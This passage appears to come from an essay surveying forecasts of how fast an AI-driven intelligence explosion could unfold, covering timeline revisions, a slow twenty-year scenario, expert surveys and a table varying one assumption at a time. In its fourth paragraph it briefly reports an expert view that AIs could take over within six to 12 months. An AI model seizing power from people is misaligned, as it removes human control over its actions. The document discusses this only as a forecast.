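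In 2026 the forecast start of takeoff moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had come to think that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on one-year tasks instead of three-year tasks. The second change alone moves the date about six months earlier, because cutting the task length to a third saves 1.6 doublings of four months each.

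Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to estimate how many times faster AI makes a laboratory's engineers, subtract one, and extrapolate the doubling time of the remainder. For example, if engineers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, which means engineers are five times as fast. This measure is closer to what matters for the loop, but it depends on productivity estimates, which are hard to get right.

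METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic had a larger effect. METR thought that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2<sup>0.8</sup>. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless people deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

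In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting and notes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the predicted date a lot. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic definition of slow takeoff, now thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months.

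These revisions depend heavily on data from one company, and they mostly concern when takeoff will start. Faster research with AI's help is also evidence for a shorter takeoff, but moving the predicted start from 2030 to 2027 doesn't by itself shorten the predicted takeoff.

### The slow forecasts

Nesov's 20-year scenario begins with AI that can build its own successors but learns new skills only when someone trains the next model. In his account, such AI could need centuries to invent a faster way to learn if it kept working at its initial speed. The rounds of training are slow, and they speed up only once robots have built far more computing power.

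| Stage | Length | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI can build its own successors | Starting point | 2028–2032 |
| AI makes robots useful for most kinds of work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Factories convert to making robots | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Robot-run industry grows 1,000-fold | 10 years | 2044–2050 |

Nesov bases his estimate for the conversion stage on the size of today's car industry and on how long suppliers took to reorganise around AI chips after ChatGPT. The last stage needs robots because of its scale. He expects training the largest model of 2031 to take 10 gigawatts of chips. A thousand times as much would be 10,000 gigawatts, almost three times the electricity the world now generates.

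He presents this as an upper bound. His actual forecast is much faster, with a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. In the discussion of *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, he says that if nothing new turns up, his scenario will probably allow a fast software takeoff by 2040–2045 and almost certainly by 2050. But he wouldn't be very surprised if another 15 years passed without a good method for continual learning, since researchers have worked on the problem for a long time.

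One commenter replies with Dwarkesh Patel's argument that developers can easily check whether a new method trains a small model with less computation, so they can train AI to find such methods, and perhaps even to judge which will work at larger scale. Nesov answers that good judgement won't help much while learning stays slow. Another commenter expects investors to pay for mass production of robots before the robots are profitable, as investors did with data centres, and says this would shorten the early stages.

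The bound is uncertain because it assumes robot-run industry doubles every year, which nobody has observed. If each doubling took two years, the sequence would take 25 to 28 years. If each took seven, roughly the doubling time of China's economy in its fastest decades, the sequence would take 75 to 78 years. That is very close to a human lifetime, but it assumes that nobody invents a better way for AI to learn in that time and that AI does nothing to speed up its own industry.

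Other arguments for a timeline of decades are mainly about a late start. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov suggests that reaching the crucial thresholds might take decades if reasoning training mostly brings out abilities that models already had and the models of about 2030 fall short. Takeoff would then start late, but it could still be short.

Robin Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky is also about whether one firm would outgrow everyone else, rather than about speed. In their 2008 debate, later published as a book, Hanson imagined a firm that uses its tools to build better tools for itself, and asked whether investors should believe it would outgrow all others. He compared it with Douglas Engelbart's team, which tried something similar in the 1960s and didn't take over the world. Hanson expects useful improvements to spread through many firms. But his estimates from past growth modes allow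 the economy to double within weeks or months after the next transition, so his view doesn't imply a takeoff that lasts for generations.

### Surveys and the September 2026 warning

Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. According to GovAI, they note that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. They cite preliminary evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. The one date they give, as reported by Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, comes from some tentative extrapolations, which suggest that AI could do months-long research projects on its own by mid-2028. That date is a forecast of when automation might arrive.

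According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the authors accept that limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could stop an explosion or keep it from starting. The list of names shows that scientists inside and outside rival companies take the possibility of a months-long takeoff seriously, but it doesn't measure how likely one is.

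Survey questions have been narrower. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that AI doing most research and development would create a feedback loop, making technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% thought this at least 50% likely. The question didn't specify when AI would take over research, so someone could think the feedback loop likely and still not expect it to start until 2080.

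In METR's 2025 pilot study, experts gave a median probability of 20% to a threefold acceleration of AI progress by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 8%. METR's later estimate for Anthropic makes both medians look low, though it covers only one company.

Experts also disagree about whether to expect an acceleration at all. In its report on a July 2025 workshop, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that some observers think AI's growing role in research points to full automation and perhaps rapid acceleration, while others see it as only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

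### Changing one assumption at a time

Dividing distance by speed, as Davidson does, is a simple way to compare the disagreements. His distance is four orders of magnitude, and his average speed without AI's help is half an order of magnitude a year. If AI speeds up progress by a factor that rises steadily from one at the start to about three at the halfway point and ten at the end, the four orders of magnitude take 18, 10, 6 and 3 months, or 3.1 years in total. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

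| Change | Takeoff time |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 years |
| Distance is one order of magnitude | 9 months |
| Distance is eight orders of magnitude | 6.3 years |
| AI gives no help | 8 years |
| AI's speed-up rises to 100-fold | 1.7 years |
| Speed without AI is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year | 2.2 years |
| Speed without AI is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | 3.9 years |
| A fifth of the work can't go any faster | 4.1 years |

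The distance matters most, with an eightfold difference between the extremes, followed by AI's own help at nearly fivefold and the speed without AI at less than twofold. Combining all the fastest assumptions gives about four months, and combining all the slowest gives about 20 years. The four-month figure is too short, since even in the unchanged scenario the last order of magnitude takes only three months, less time than a typical frontier training run.

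A slower trend usually makes less difference than people expect. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in just a few years. The amount of research work AI could do was growing more than 20-fold a year, and Forethought considers a case where improvement slows to half that rate. Growing 20-fold every two years, it would increase about three-million-fold in a decade.

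For the unchanged scenario to take 80 years, AI would have to give no help at all, and the speed without it would have to fall to a tenth of Davidson's average. The takeoff could also stall partway if Davidson was wrong to assume that enough computation could have produced human-level AI even with the ideas of 2020. The table can't include this possibility, because if today's methods can't get there at any affordable scale, nobody can state the distance in orders of magnitude.
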